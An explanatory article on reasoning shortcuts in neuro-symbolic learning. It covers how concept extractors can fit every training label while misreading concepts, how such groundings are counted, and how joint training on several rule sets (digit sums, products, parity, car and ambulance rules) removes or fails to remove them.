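# Training one concept extractor on several logical tasks to remove reasoning shortcuts

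## How can a network obey the rules and still misread its concepts?

A neuro-symbolic model combines a neural network with rules that people have written. The network turns raw input, such as a camera image, into discrete properties called concepts ("red light", "pedestrian", "the digit 4"), and the rules turn those concepts into an answer. Engineers like this design because the answers follow the rules, and because people can inspect the concepts and reuse them in other systems. But the model can get every training answer right while the network misreads the concepts, a known failure called a reasoning shortcut. One remedy is to train the same network under several sets of rules at once, so that a misreading that gives right answers under one set gives wrong answers under another. How well this can work depends on how many misreadings a task allows.

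*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the failure with a self-driving car. The car's rule is to stop if an image shows a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise to go. Suppose the network reports "red light" whenever the image contains either one, and never reports a pedestrian. The rule gives "stop" in both cases, so the car makes no training error, however many images it trains on. Now suppose engineers put the same network in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency but must still stop for people. The ambulance could fail to stop for a pedestrian because the network reports a red light instead.

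| In the scene | Network reports | Car's action | Ambulance's action | Ambulance should |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | nothing | go (correct) | go | go |
| red light | red light | stop (correct) | go | go |
| pedestrian | red light | stop (correct) | go | stop |
| both | red light | stop (correct) | go | stop |

The names of the concepts make this easy to miss. A programmer who writes "pedestrian" into a rule assumes the symbol means pedestrian, as it would in an ordinary logic program. Here the name is only a tag on one output of a network, and nothing in the training ties it to people on the road. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a survey by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), points out that misread concepts do no harm when the only aim is accurate, rule-abiding answers on inputs like the training data. They do harm when someone reuses them, tries to verify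 formally that the car always stops for people, or relies on them to explain a decision. The car's explanation would cite a red light, for example, when it had stopped for a pedestrian crossing an otherwise empty junction.

### Training on answers alone

The concept extractor is the network that maps raw input to concepts. The rules form the knowledge base, K, which links concepts to answers, called labels, and sometimes links concepts to one another. Developers usually train on labels only. They have a record of what the car should do in each image, but not of every light and pedestrian, because marking those is expensive. The training objective therefore has no term that compares the reported concepts with the true ones.

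Robin Manhaeve and colleagues worked this way in *DeepProbLog* (2018), which introduced a programming language for such models. In their running example, the model sees two images of handwritten digits, and the training data give only their sum. They expected that the digit network "can then be reused for arbitrary tasks involving digits". The extended version, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), describes the digit classifier's output as a latent representation because only the sums are labeled. The expectation is sound for this example but not for the car, and counting explains the difference.

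### Counting the readings that fit

Each input has true concept values g. The knowledge base determines the label map β, which maps concept values to labels. In the driving case, β(pedestrian, no red light) = stop. The grounding α maps the true concept values to the values the network outputs. The intended grounding is the identity, α(g) = g. The support is the set of combinations of true concept values that occur in the training data.

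A grounding gives every training label correctly when

**β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support.**

A reasoning shortcut is any unintended grounding for which the rules yield the same label from the reported concepts as from the true ones. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) notes that gradient descent has no mechanism for escaping a shortcut, because the shortcut already maximises the training objective.

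Theorem 2 of Marconato and colleagues gives the number of optimal solutions as the number of groundings α in A that satisfy the condition above, where A is the set of groundings the extractor can represent. The intended grounding is always one of them, so the number of shortcuts is this count minus one. (The 2026 survey's formula already subtracts the one.) In the driving example with two concepts, suppose all four combinations occur and the extractor can read any combination as any other. The network must read the empty scene as empty, but it may read each of the three "stop" scenes as any of the three. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 groundings, 26 of them wrong, though counting them in anything larger than a toy case requires software.

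The theorem assumes that the input determines the concepts and that the concepts determine the label. The first assumption means that the image always contains enough information to recover the true concept values, whatever the handwriting or the weather. It fails if a pedestrian is hidden behind a van. The second holds for addition, since two digits determine their sum. It fails for a rule that requires stopping for pedestrians and red lights but allows either stopping or going on an empty road. Both assumptions hold in most of the standard test problems but are less likely to hold on real roads.

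The theorem also covers only deterministic groundings, which send each combination of true values to exactly one combination of reported values.

### Sixty ways to add up

The 2026 survey has a small example that is worth working through. The extractor looks at each digit image separately and can report anything from 0 to 9. The training data contain two kinds of example: a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. A grounding fits if

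α(4) + α(5) = 9 and α(3) + α(2) = 5.

The first equation has ten solutions, from 0 + 9 to 9 + 0, and the second has six, from 0 + 5 to 5 + 0. The equations have no digit in common, so any solution of one can be combined with any solution of the other, which gives 10 × 6 = 60 groundings that fit. One is correct and the other 59 are shortcuts. This counts only how the network reads the four digits in the data; how it would read a 7 is unknown. One of the shortcuts reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. The sums are then 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, which match the labels, so checking the labels would not reveal the error.

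Another ten thousand images of the same two pairs would leave the count at 60, but new combinations can reduce it. Marconato and colleagues add two: a pair of 5s with the label 10, and a 5 and a 3 with the label 8. The pair of 5s forces α(5) = 5. The original equation for 4 and 5 then forces α(4) = 4, the new equation for 5 and 3 forces α(3) = 3, and α(2) = 2 follows, so the count drops to 1.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat shortcuts as the unintended solutions of a constraint problem, and their opening example has the same structure. Four network outputs must take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, each used once, with the first and last summing to 3 and the middle two summing to 3. Eight assignments satisfy these constraints, because the values within each pair can be swapped independently and the two pairs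 can exchange values. Requiring a different value for each output therefore does not by itself guarantee the intended reading.

### Three ways of training with rules

Everything so far applies regardless of how the rules enter the training. Three methods recur in the literature, and they differ a good deal in how they add the rules.

DeepProbLog computes a label's probability by summing the probabilities of all concept combinations that imply it, and training maximises the probability of the correct label. The Semantic Loss adds to an ordinary classification loss a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the extractor gives to concept combinations compatible with the correct label. With this method, a neural layer predicts the label directly at test time, without using the rules. Logic Tensor Networks translate the rules into fuzzy logic, where truth values range from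 0 to 1 and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. Training pushes the truth value of the rules towards 1.

For example, an image labeled "stop" shows a pedestrian, but the network assigns probability 0 to a pedestrian and 1 to a red light. DeepProbLog gives "stop" a probability of 1, the Semantic Loss is −log 1 = 0, and the fuzzy "or" gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so each method is at its optimum. The same holds for any deterministic grounding that gives the right labels, because all three methods agree with ordinary logic when every concept has probability 0 or 1. Marconato and colleagues prove that if the concepts determine the label, the three methods have exactly the same deterministic shortcuts, so switching between methods removes none of them.

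The methods differ when the network splits its probability between concept combinations. Suppose it gives probability one half to "only a red light" and one half to "only a pedestrian". Both combinations lead to "stop", so this is another optimum for the probabilistic methods. The fuzzy "or" gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75, which is not optimal. (Many extractors predict each concept independently and cannot represent this kind of either-or.) For the probabilistic methods, the theorem still largely covers such split shortcuts, because under the two assumptions above every optimum is a mixture of deterministic optima. If the count of deterministic optima is 1, there are no other optima.

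### One digit at a time, or the whole image

The digit example assumed a per-item extractor, which applies one network to each item separately and so reads a 5 the same way wherever it appears. This property is known in the literature as "disentanglement". An unrestricted extractor reads the whole input at once and can map any combination of concepts to any other. It may read a 5 as a 5 next to a 3 and as a 1 next to a 4. It may also report the two digits in the wrong order, which would go undetected because their sum stays the same.

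No digit occurs twice in the two original pairs, so this freedom makes no difference there, and 60 groundings fit either way. Adding the two extra pairs leaves the per-item extractor with a single grounding. The unrestricted extractor can read the pair of 5s as any of nine pairs that sum to 10 and the 5 and 3 as any of nine pairs that sum to 8, independently of everything else, so it has 60 × 9 × 9 = 4,860 groundings that fit. That is more than it had before the new examples, because it can misread each new combination separately.

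*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) gives a closed formula for the number of groundings that fit complete data in the unrestricted case. If M concept combinations lead to the same label, the network may read each of them as any of the M, which makes M^M possibilities for that label. The total is the product over all labels. The paper's example is the parity of three bits, where the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. Four combinations lead to each label, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 groundings fit. For sums of two digits, with all 100 pairs in the data, the formula gives a 79-digit number.

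A per-item extractor has exactly one grounding on those 100 pairs. Two copies of a digit c sum to 2c, so α(c) + α(c) = 2c, and α(c) must be c. Manhaeve and colleagues were therefore right to expect a reusable digit network, because they applied one classifier to each image and had all the pairs.

These counts matter because training does not seem to favor the intended grounding. Marconato and colleagues trained unrestricted extractors on complete data, kept 30 near-optimal models for each method, and checked how many had learned a shortcut. On three-bit parity, all of them had. On digit sums, the share was 96.7% for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for the Semantic Loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks. When extractors were restricted to reading each item separately, the share was zero in every case. The problems were chosen to be easy so that models could get close to the optimum, which is also where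 the theorem applies most directly.

Reading items separately doesn't always remove every shortcut. For the parity of two bits, it cuts the number of concept mappings that give the right answer from 16 to 2. One is correct, and the other reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. The method also requires items that can be separated. This is easy for two digits side by side, but in a street scene someone has to supply boxes around the objects, or an object detector has to predict them, which introduces its own errors.

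### What sets the count

Marconato and colleagues conclude from the formula that the rules, the data, the loss and the architecture determine the number of shortcuts. The data determine the support, and each additional combination in it adds a condition that α must meet. The architecture determines A, the groundings available to begin with.

Which groundings are optimal depends on the loss. Suppose developers add a penalty that is low only if a second network can rebuild each image from the reported concepts. A grounding that reads both 2 and 5 as 4 then no longer scores perfectly, because the second network would have to rebuild two different digits from the same reported 4. Of the 60 groundings in the digit example, the penalty would rule out the 24 that merge digits. The other 36 keep all four digits distinct, but 35 of them are still wrong.

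The remaining factor is the rules, which act through β. The 2026 survey compares two labels computed from the same two bits, C₁ and C₂. The label 2C₁ + C₂ has a different value for each of the four combinations, so a network that gets every label right has to get every bit right. The label "C₁ or C₂" has the same value for three of the combinations. The driving rule, "stop for a pedestrian or a red light", has this form and 27 groundings. Developers can't change that rule to 2C₁ + C₂, but they can give the same extractor a second task with a different label map. α then has to satisfy both maps, and some of the wrong groundings may fail the second.

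## What does training on several tasks at once rule out?

Suppose the engineers train the network on both vehicles' rules from the start. Every image now has two labels, one for the car (stop for a pedestrian or a red light) and one for an ambulance in an emergency (stop for a pedestrian only). The empty scene has the labels "go, go" and a lone red light has "stop, go". No other scene has either combination, so the network has to read both of these scenes correctly. A lone pedestrian and a pedestrian with a red light both have "stop, stop", so the network may read each of them as either one. That leaves 2 × 2 = 4 groundings, compared with 27 under the car's rule alone. In all four, the network reports every pedestrian, so the ambulance no longer drives at people. The three wrong groundings only misreport the red light, and only when a pedestrian is also in the scene.

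In joint training, one concept extractor learns from the summed losses of several tasks, each with its own knowledge base and labels. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues proved exactly which groundings joint training does not rule out.

### The joint loss and its optima

Number the tasks from 1 to T. Task t has a knowledge base K_t and a label map β_t, and each input x has a label y_t for each task. For DeepProbLog, joint training maximises

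**L = L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T,**

where L_t is the average of log p(y_t | x; K_t) over the training inputs. Adding log-probabilities is the same as multiplying probabilities, so L measures how much probability the model gives to all T labels of an input together. Some developers average the losses instead of summing them, which only divides L by T.

Proposition 4 of Marconato and colleagues keeps the two assumptions of their counting theorem, that the input determines the concepts and the concepts determine the labels. The deterministic optima of L are then the groundings α in A with

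**β_t(α(g)) = β_t(g) for every g in the support and every task t.**

A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0, and no L_t can exceed 0. L_t equals 0 exactly when the model gives probability 1 to the correct label on every training input, which for a deterministic grounding means that the grounding fits task t. The intended grounding fits every task, so all its terms are 0 and the maximum of L is 0. If another grounding reaches this maximum, its terms sum to 0 and none is positive, so each term is 0 and the grounding fits every task. Conversely, any grounding that fits every task scores 0 and is an optimum.

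The argument depends mainly on the intended grounding being best for all the tasks at once. When objectives conflict, a solution can make up for a poor result on one with a good result on another. A shortcut can't do that here, because no task's objective can exceed 0, which the intended grounding reaches on every task. The same argument works for the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, since the intended grounding also attains the best value of each of their terms.

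The condition is the same as for a single task whose label is the whole list (y₁, …, y_T) and whose knowledge base is the conjunction of K₁ to K_T, so results about single tasks carry over. In the closed formula for unrestricted extractors on complete data, M concept combinations with the same label contribute a factor of M^M. For joint training, the same formula applies with combinations grouped by their whole list of labels. Sums of two digits alone gave a 79-digit number of groundings. The sum and product together determine the two digits up to their order, so each of the 45 pairs of different digits shares its list of labels only with its reverse, and each double has a list that no other combination has. The count falls to 4⁴⁵, which has 28 digits. A third task, "is the first digit larger?", separates each pair from its reverse and reduces the count to 1. In general, an unrestricted extractor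 on complete data has no shortcuts only if no two combinations share their entire list of labels.

A new task on the same inputs adds conditions on the concept extractor and removes none, so it can't increase the number of reasoning shortcuts. But it may not reduce the number either. For example, if the model is already trained to predict a sum, also training it to predict whether the sum is odd rules out no more shortcuts.

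### Sum, product and comparison on two pairs

The two-pair example from the 2026 survey by Marconato and colleagues is small enough to check by hand. The data contain a 4 with a 5 and a 3 with a 2, and a per-item extractor can report any digit from 0 to 9 for each, which makes 10,000 possible groundings. Suppose the available tasks are finding the sum, finding the product, and deciding whether the first digit is larger than the second. The pairs share no digits, so the total number of groundings that fit is the number of readings that fit the first pair times the number that fit the second.

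| Tasks | Readings of (4, 5) that fit | Readings of (3, 2) that fit | Surviving groundings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Product | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Comparison | 55 | 45 | 2,475 |
| Sum and comparison | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Product and comparison | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum and product | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A product of 20 can only come from 4 × 5 or 5 × 4, while a product of 6 can come from 1 × 6, 2 × 3 or either of these reversed. The comparison rules out far fewer readings. Because 4 is not larger than 5, it allows any reading whose first digit is at most its second, which is 55 of the 100 possible readings.

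One of the 59 shortcuts for the sum reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. The comparison task rules it out, because the first digit of the second pair should be the larger one and 1 is not larger than 4. But the survey points out that a similar shortcut survives, which still reads 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 but reads 3 as 4 and 2 as 1. The sums are still 9 and 5, and both comparisons are right.

The survey then recommends the product as a better task to combine with the sum and states that only the intended mapping predicts both. This is wrong for the two pairs it uses, because neither task depends on the order of the digits. Swapping 4 and 5 leaves their sum at 9 and their product at 20, and swapping 3 and 2 leaves theirs at 5 and 6. Either swap can occur with or without the other, so four groundings fit the data, and three of them are wrong. The statement would be true if the data also contained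 a 5 with a 3, labeled 8 for the sum. The first two pairs limit α(5) to 4 or 5 and α(3) to 2 or 3, and only 5 and 3 add up to 8. The readings of 4 and 2 then follow.

The table also shows that a task's strength on its own doesn't reliably predict how much it adds to another task. The comparison alone leaves 2,475 groundings and the sum alone leaves 60, but adding the comparison to the product leaves 2, while adding the sum leaves 4. The comparison rules out the swap of 4 and 5, which both the product and the sum allow.

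In *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, He and Li (2025) measure how many concept values are still in doubt, which a count of survivors doesn't show. Like Takemura and colleagues, they treat the training examples as a constraint problem. They define the disagreement d as the number of concept values that are not mapped the same way in every solution. With L concept values in total, the expected concept error after training on unlimited data is at most d/L. For the four digits that occur here, the two survivors of product and comparison agree on 4 and 5 but differ on 3 and 2, so d/L = 2/4. There is no digit on which all four survivors of sum and product agree, so the bound is 4/4, which guarantees nothing. With all three tasks, d is 0, and He and Li prove that in this case the concept error goes to zero exactly when the label error does.

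### What the result depends on

Joint training rules out every grounding except those common to all the tasks, provided that several conditions hold. Some of these conditions are easy to break without noticing.

The proof requires the tasks to share a concept extractor, including the layers that output the concepts. If the sum and the product each had their own digit network, the loss would split into two parts with no shared parameters. The first network could learn any of 60 groundings and the second any of 8, just as if each had trained alone. Many multi-task networks share early layers but have separate output layers for each task. If those separate layers produce the concepts and are flexible enough, each can still learn its own grounding.

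The tasks must also label the same inputs. Suppose the data give only the sum for the 4 and 5, and only the product for the 3 and 2. Ten readings fit the first pair and four fit the second, so 40 groundings remain, compared with 4 when both pairs have both labels. If the labels are swapped, 2 × 6 = 12 remain. In both cases, the remaining groundings are still those that fit every task, as long as each task is checked on its own support. But the tasks can no longer be treated as one task with the conjunction of their knowledge bases, because that task would have both labels for both pairs.

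Strictly, the tasks don't need the same photographs, only the same combinations of concept values, because a grounding acts on concept values. But the proof assumes that every task's inputs come from one distribution. If all the car's images came from daytime and all the ambulance's from night, a flexible network could use one grounding by day and another by night. Each grounding would then only have to fit one task, as if the developers had trained two separate extractors.

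Another condition is that every task's loss reaches its optimum. If it does, the task weights make no difference as long as they are positive, because multiplying the losses by positive numbers doesn't change when they all equal 0. If the losses haven't reached their optimum, the weights can matter a lot. Suppose a network has learned a shortcut that fits the sum but not the product, and it gives the correct product a probability of only 0.01. The product loss is then −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, for each example. If the product task has a weight of 0.01, this shrinks to 0.046, which is easy to mistake for the small error that remains at the end of any training run. Training on one task and then on the next doesn't automatically satisfy the condition, because the first task's loss can rise again during the second.

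Sometimes the losses cannot all reach their optimum. The survey notes that concept smoothing, a technique that keeps the network's concept predictions from becoming certain, may prevent the model from reaching maximum likelihood. The same thing happens if the extractor is too limited to represent the intended grounding, or if the tasks' rules contradict each other on the data. No solution is then best for every task, so the optimum is a compromise that does depend on the weights. He and Li assume that such conflicts do not occur.

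Finally, the labels must be free of noise, and the concepts must determine them. Suppose the labels always give the product of 4 and 5 as 21. No two digits with the sum 9 have the product 21, so no grounding fits both tasks. Labels that gave the product as 18 would be worse. The digits 3 and 6 have the sum 9 and the product 18, so only wrong groundings would fit both tasks perfectly. With the sum alone, the intended grounding would still fit.

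A different problem arises when the rules allow more than one label for the same concepts. Marconato and colleagues prove that there may then be optima that split probability between concept combinations, none of which is optimal alone, and that these may be the only optima. Suppose the rules allow either stopping or going on an empty road, and require going at a green light with nobody in the way. In the training data, drivers go on 75% of the empty roads. By default, DeepProbLog divides probability equally between the labels that the rules allow, so the correct reading, "empty road", gives "go" a probability of 50%. A network that gives probability one half to "empty road" and one half to "green light" gives "go" a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 75%, which matches the data. The intended grounding is then not an optimum, so the proof of Proposition 4, which starts from the premise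 that it is one, doesn't apply. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues describe a theory that doesn't assume the rules determine the label as technically challenging, and nobody seems to have one yet.

### Mixtures of groundings

Proposition 4 counts deterministic groundings, but a network can also spread its probability over several groundings. Could such a mixture satisfy two tasks even if no single grounding in it satisfies both? For example, the network might put half its probability on a grounding that fits only the sums and half on one that fits only the products.

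With the probabilistic methods, a label's probability reaches 1 only if every concept combination with nonzero probability implies that label. In joint training this must hold for each task's label, so every combination in the mixture must fit every task. Every optimum of joint training is therefore a mixture of groundings that fit every task.

Some of these mixtures remain optimal after joint training on the car's and the ambulance's rules. The network must report a pedestrian with probability 1 whenever there is one, but in those scenes it may give the red light any probability between 0 and 1, because neither label depends on the light. There are infinitely many such optima, all mixtures of the four deterministic ones.

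Sum and product allow the 4 and 5 to be read as either (4, 5) or (5, 4), and an equal mixture of these two readings would also be optimal. In that mixture, the network must read the second digit as 4 whenever it reads the first as 5. DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss, in the versions that Marconato and colleagues analyze, cannot represent this mixture because they predict each concept independently. An independent extractor that gave 4 and 5 equal probability for each image would assign a probability of one quarter to each of (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 4) and (5, 5), so the sum would be 9 only half the time. For an independent extractor, the four deterministic groundings are the only optima of sum and product on the two pairs.

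Fuzzy logic needs a separate argument, because its truth values are not sums of probabilities. The survey warns that for certain problems the best fuzzy truth value may not correspond to any true-or-false solution of the rules. Bortolotti and colleagues state a general condition that excludes unwanted mixtures, which they call extremality. It concerns the inference layer ω, the part of the model that turns concept probabilities into label probabilities. Take two concept combinations c and c′ with different most likely labels, and mix them in any proportion λ between 0 and 1. Extremality requires that

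**max ω(λc + (1 − λ)c′) < max(max ω(c), max ω(c′)),**

where max ω(·) is the probability of the most likely label. In other words, hedging between two combinations that lead to different labels must cost some confidence in the label. Addition with DeepProbLog satisfies this. The digits 0 and 1 give the sum 1 with certainty, 0 and 2 give the sum 2 with certainty, and an equal mixture gives each sum a probability of only one half. A layer that first picked the most probable combination and then output its label with certainty would violate the condition, since a network that was split 60 to 40 would lose nothing by it.

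In their identifiability theorem, Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if a problem has no deterministic shortcuts and the inference layer satisfies extremality, every model that attains maximum likelihood has the intended concepts. The theorem covers the harder case in which the model also learns the rules, and the survey restates it for rules given in advance. According to the survey, extremality holds for DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss, and for Logic Tensor Networks if their fuzzy operators are t-norms and t-conorms, a standard family.

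This means that developers who have brought the deterministic count down to 1 through joint training don't also have to search for harmful mixtures. A mixture of two combinations is penalised if at least one task gives them different labels, even if every other task gives them the same label. The theorem doesn't rule out harmful mixtures while any deterministic shortcut remains.

### Close to the optimum

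In practice, training usually ends with a small label error rather than zero. *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2023) bounds the concept error in that case. An extractor reads each of k items separately, the items are drawn independently from the same source, and a known rule maps the k concept values to a label. The bound holds under a condition called unambiguity, which requires that for any two different values c and c′, k copies of c have a different label from k copies of c′. Sums and products satisfy this condition, but the parity of two bits does not, since two 0s and two 1s both give 0.

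Under this condition, as the label error goes to zero,

**concept error ≤ C × (label error)^(1/k),**

where C is a constant that does not depend on the label error. Without the condition there is no bound of any kind: a model can have a label error of 0 and a concept error of 1, as happens with parity when it swaps 0 and 1.

The formula contains a root because unambiguity guarantees a wrong label only when all k items of an example have the same true value i and the extractor reads them all as j. If a share p of all items have true value i and are read as j, the chance of such an example is p^k. When k is 2, a 1% misreading therefore guarantees a label error of only 0.01%. For two digits, summing over the 90 possible confusions between ten digits gives a constant of about 9.5. In the worst case, a low label error guarantees little about the concepts. A label error of one in 10,000 limits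 the concept error only to about 9.5%, and one in 1,000 limits it only to about 30%.

The worst case can occur with products. If 99% of the digits are 0 and 1% are 1, and the extractor reads every 1 as 2, the product is wrong only when both digits are 1, so the label error is 0.01% while the concept error is 1%. Sums behave better because changing any single digit changes the sum. For rules with this additional property, Wang and colleagues prove a bound without the root, in which the concept error is at most a constant times the label error. In the same example, the sum is wrong whenever at least one digit is 1, which is 1.99% of the time.

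The difference also affects how much data training needs. In their results, the number of examples that guarantees a concept error below ε grows roughly as 1/ε^k under unambiguity alone, and as 1/ε if the additional property also holds. For two digits (k = 2) and a target error of 1%, these terms are 10,000 and 100, before constants.

Wang and colleagues analyze single tasks, but their bound extends to joint training if one treats the list of labels as a single label that is wrong when any part is wrong. Adding the sum to the product then replaces the square-root bound with the linear one. So an extra task can help even where the first task has no shortcuts, because misreadings then cause more label error. Two tasks can also satisfy unambiguity together when neither does alone. Suppose one task asks for the remainder when the sum of two digits is divided by 3, and the other for the remainder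 when it is divided by 5. The first gives two 0s the same label as two 3s, and the second gives them the same label as two 5s. Together, the tasks give each of the ten pairs of equal digits its own list of labels.

The analysis relies on one classifier for all the items. Wang and colleagues show that even a stricter form of unambiguity is not enough when one network reads the left digit and another reads the right. In their example, the left image is always a 1 and the right image is always a 7. If the left network reads its image as 7 and the right network reads its image as 1, the sum is still 8. To exclude this, they assume that each classifier's error rate stays below some fixed limit short of 100%. A small set of directly labeled images can establish that limit with high probability.

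The bound depends as much on independent draws as on unambiguity. Addition satisfies unambiguity, yet 59 shortcuts fit the sums in the two-pair example. If the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5 were drawn independently and equally often, one example in sixteen would be a pair of 4s, and the extractor would have to read 4 correctly to fit the label of 8. The two-pair data contain no doubles, so the bound doesn't apply to them, however low the label error gets.

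## Which shortcuts survive because every task shares them?

A shortcut survives joint training if it changes no task's label. For example, a network trained on the car's and the ambulance's rules could still misclassify a red light whenever the scene also contained a pedestrian. Adding a bus, a lorry and a taxi that all follow the car's rule would not remove this shortcut, because their labels don't depend on the red light in those scenes either.

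### Cells of equal labels

A label map sorts the concept combinations into cells, each holding all the combinations with the same label. The car's rule has two cells: the empty scene, and the three scenes in which the car must stop. The ambulance's rule also has two: the scenes without a pedestrian, and the scenes with one. In joint training, two combinations share a cell only if every task gives them the same label, so a new task can split cells but can't merge them. The resulting partition is called the common refinement of the two rules' partitions. It has three cells here: the empty scene, the lone red light, and the two scenes with a pedestrian.

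As before, with an unrestricted extractor and complete data, a cell with M members contributes a factor of M^M to the number of groundings that fit. Three bits make a better test than the two vehicles because the tasks have more differences to ignore. Suppose the first task is parity (is the number of 1s odd?) and the second is majority (are at least two of the bits 1?). The developers then add the first bit as a label, and after that the second bit.

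| Tasks | Cell sizes | Groundings that fit | Of these, one-to-one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity | 4, 4 | 65,536 | 576 |
| Parity and majority | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 729 | 36 |
| The same and the first bit | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 16 | 4 |
| The same and the second bit | eight cells of 1 | 1 | 1 |

Parity and majority together determine how many of the three bits are 1. The combinations 000 and 111 therefore each have their own pair of labels, but 001, 010 and 100 share a pair, and so do 011, 101 and 110. The network can report each of these six as any combination in its group and still get both labels right, which allows 3³ × 3³ = 729 mappings from true bits to reported bits. Adding a task that depends only on the number of 1s rules out none of these mappings. Even if the network also had to predict whether all the bits are equal, whether there is at least one 1, or how many 1s there are, it could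 still report 001 as 100 without getting any label wrong.

The last two tasks remove the remaining shortcuts, but they are in effect concept labels. To record the first bit as a task label, someone has to read it in every training example, which is the work that joint training was meant to avoid. Concept labels can be harder to spot when a task reveals a bit only in combination with another task. For example, the answer to "do the first two bits differ?" and the parity together determine the third bit.

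Some tasks split the cells without anyone annotating concepts. Suppose the input is a photograph of a shopping basket, and three bits record which of three products are in it. The number of items on the receipt leaves 729 groundings. If the products cost 1, 2 and 3 euros, the total price distinguishes the three one-product baskets from each other (1, 2 and 3 euros), and likewise the three two-product baskets (3, 4 and 5 euros). Count and price together therefore leave only the intended grounding, and the till has already recorded both. If each product cost 2 euros, the price would always be twice the count and would rule out no further groundings.

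### Relabelings and collapses

The surviving groundings are either one-to-one relabelings or collapses. A one-to-one relabeling, such as reading 001 as 010 and 010 as 001, keeps all the information, so someone who noticed it could undo it by renaming the outputs. In a collapse, the extractor reads several combinations as the same one, for example both 001 and 010 as 100, and renaming the outputs cannot recover which combination was present.

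Most survivors in the three-bit example are collapses, which map different combinations to the same one. Marconato and colleagues show that if the network has to keep all combinations distinct, a cell with M members contributes M! possibilities instead of M^M. Parity alone then leaves 4! × 4! = 576 groundings, and parity with majority leaves 3! × 3! = 36. Six of those 36 order the three bits the same way for every input. The other 30 use one order for combinations with one 1 and a different order for those with two.

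On complete data, the one-to-one relabelings that fit a task form a mathematical group, because applying two in turn gives another that fits, and each has an inverse that also fits. Joint training keeps the intersection of the tasks' groups, meaning the relabelings that belong to all of them. In the example, parity, majority, the first bit and the second bit each split the eight combinations into two sets of four, so each task's group contains 576 relabelings. Because the four tasks split the combinations differently, adding them in that order shrinks the intersection from 576 to 36, then 4, then 1. If the second task had been to decide whether the number of 1s is even, its group would have been the same as the first task's, and adding it would have removed none of the 576 relabelings.

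When the data are complete, a collapse can survive only if a swap does too. Suppose a grounding fits all the tasks but maps two values, a and b, to the same value. Exchanging a and b in an example then doesn't change the extracted concepts, so the predicted labels stay the same. Since all the predicted labels are correct, the true labels must also stay the same, so swapping a and b fits the tasks too. Developers who show that no swap fits have therefore ruled out collapses as well. The argument holds for an unrestricted extractor, where a and b are whole combinations, and for a per-item extractor, where they are values of one item.

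A symmetry shared by every task creates a shortcut only if the extractor can implement it. If three separate networks each read one bit, parity alone leaves four groundings, the intended one and three that each flip two bits. Adding majority as a second task removes those three. For example, flipping the first two bits of 001 gives 111, which changes the majority from 0 to 1. A single network that reads all three bits one at a time has no shortcuts even with parity alone. Marconato and colleagues show that two examples are enough to ensure this. The input 000 with label 0 forces the network to read 0 correctly, and 001 with label 1 then forces it to read 1 correctly.

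### Remainders of digit sums

He and Li tested a shared symmetry with a digit classifier that reads each image separately. Each task gave the remainder when the sum of two digits is divided by a fixed number. When only one-to-one readings of the ten digits are considered, the task for 2, 3 or 4 alone leaves all ten digits in doubt. Combining the tasks for 2 and 3 still leaves eight in doubt, but combining those for 3 and 4 leaves none. The results of training on handwritten digits matched this analysis, with the first pair of tasks remaining ambiguous and the second becoming learnable.

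The remainders by 2 and by 3 together determine the remainder by 6 and nothing more. Digits that are 6 apart are therefore interchangeable, so the network can swap 0 with 6, 1 with 7, 2 with 8 and 3 with 9. The digits 4 and 5 have no partner, because 10 and 11 are not digits. The four swaps are independent, so there are 2⁴ = 16 groundings. Shifting every digit by 3 would also preserve the remainders, but 1 and 7 would then both have to become 4. The remainders by 3 and 4 determine the remainder by 12, and no such swap is possible there because no two digits are 12 apart.

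If the classifier may also merge digits, the first pair of tasks leaves 320 possible groundings, and even 4 and 5 are ambiguous. The second pair still leaves only the intended grounding.

He and Li suggest that developers could collect a very large number of tasks and train on them jointly, which might lead to a "scaling law" for neuro-symbolic learning. But the number of tasks seems the wrong quantity to scale. A thousand tasks that depend only on the sum's remainder when divided by 6 would leave the same 16 groundings, while adding one task that uses the remainder when divided by 4 would remove the 15 incorrect ones.

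### Missing combinations

Much of this depends on complete data. One of the data sets that Marconato and colleagues use contains only three pairs of digits, (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). Two groundings fit when a per-item extractor is trained on the sums of these pairs, the intended one and a shortcut that reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. These two groundings don't form a group, because the shortcut merges 0 and 2 and so has no inverse. Applying the shortcut twice also doesn't fit the data: 0 and 2 would both become 0, and their sum would be 0 instead of 2.

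This shortcut is also a collapse that survives even though no swap fits the data. Swapping 0 and 2 would turn the pair of 0 and 1 into 2 and 1, which has a different sum. The data doesn't include a 2 with a 1. That pair would be labeled 3, and the shortcut would fail on it by giving 1 + 0 = 1.

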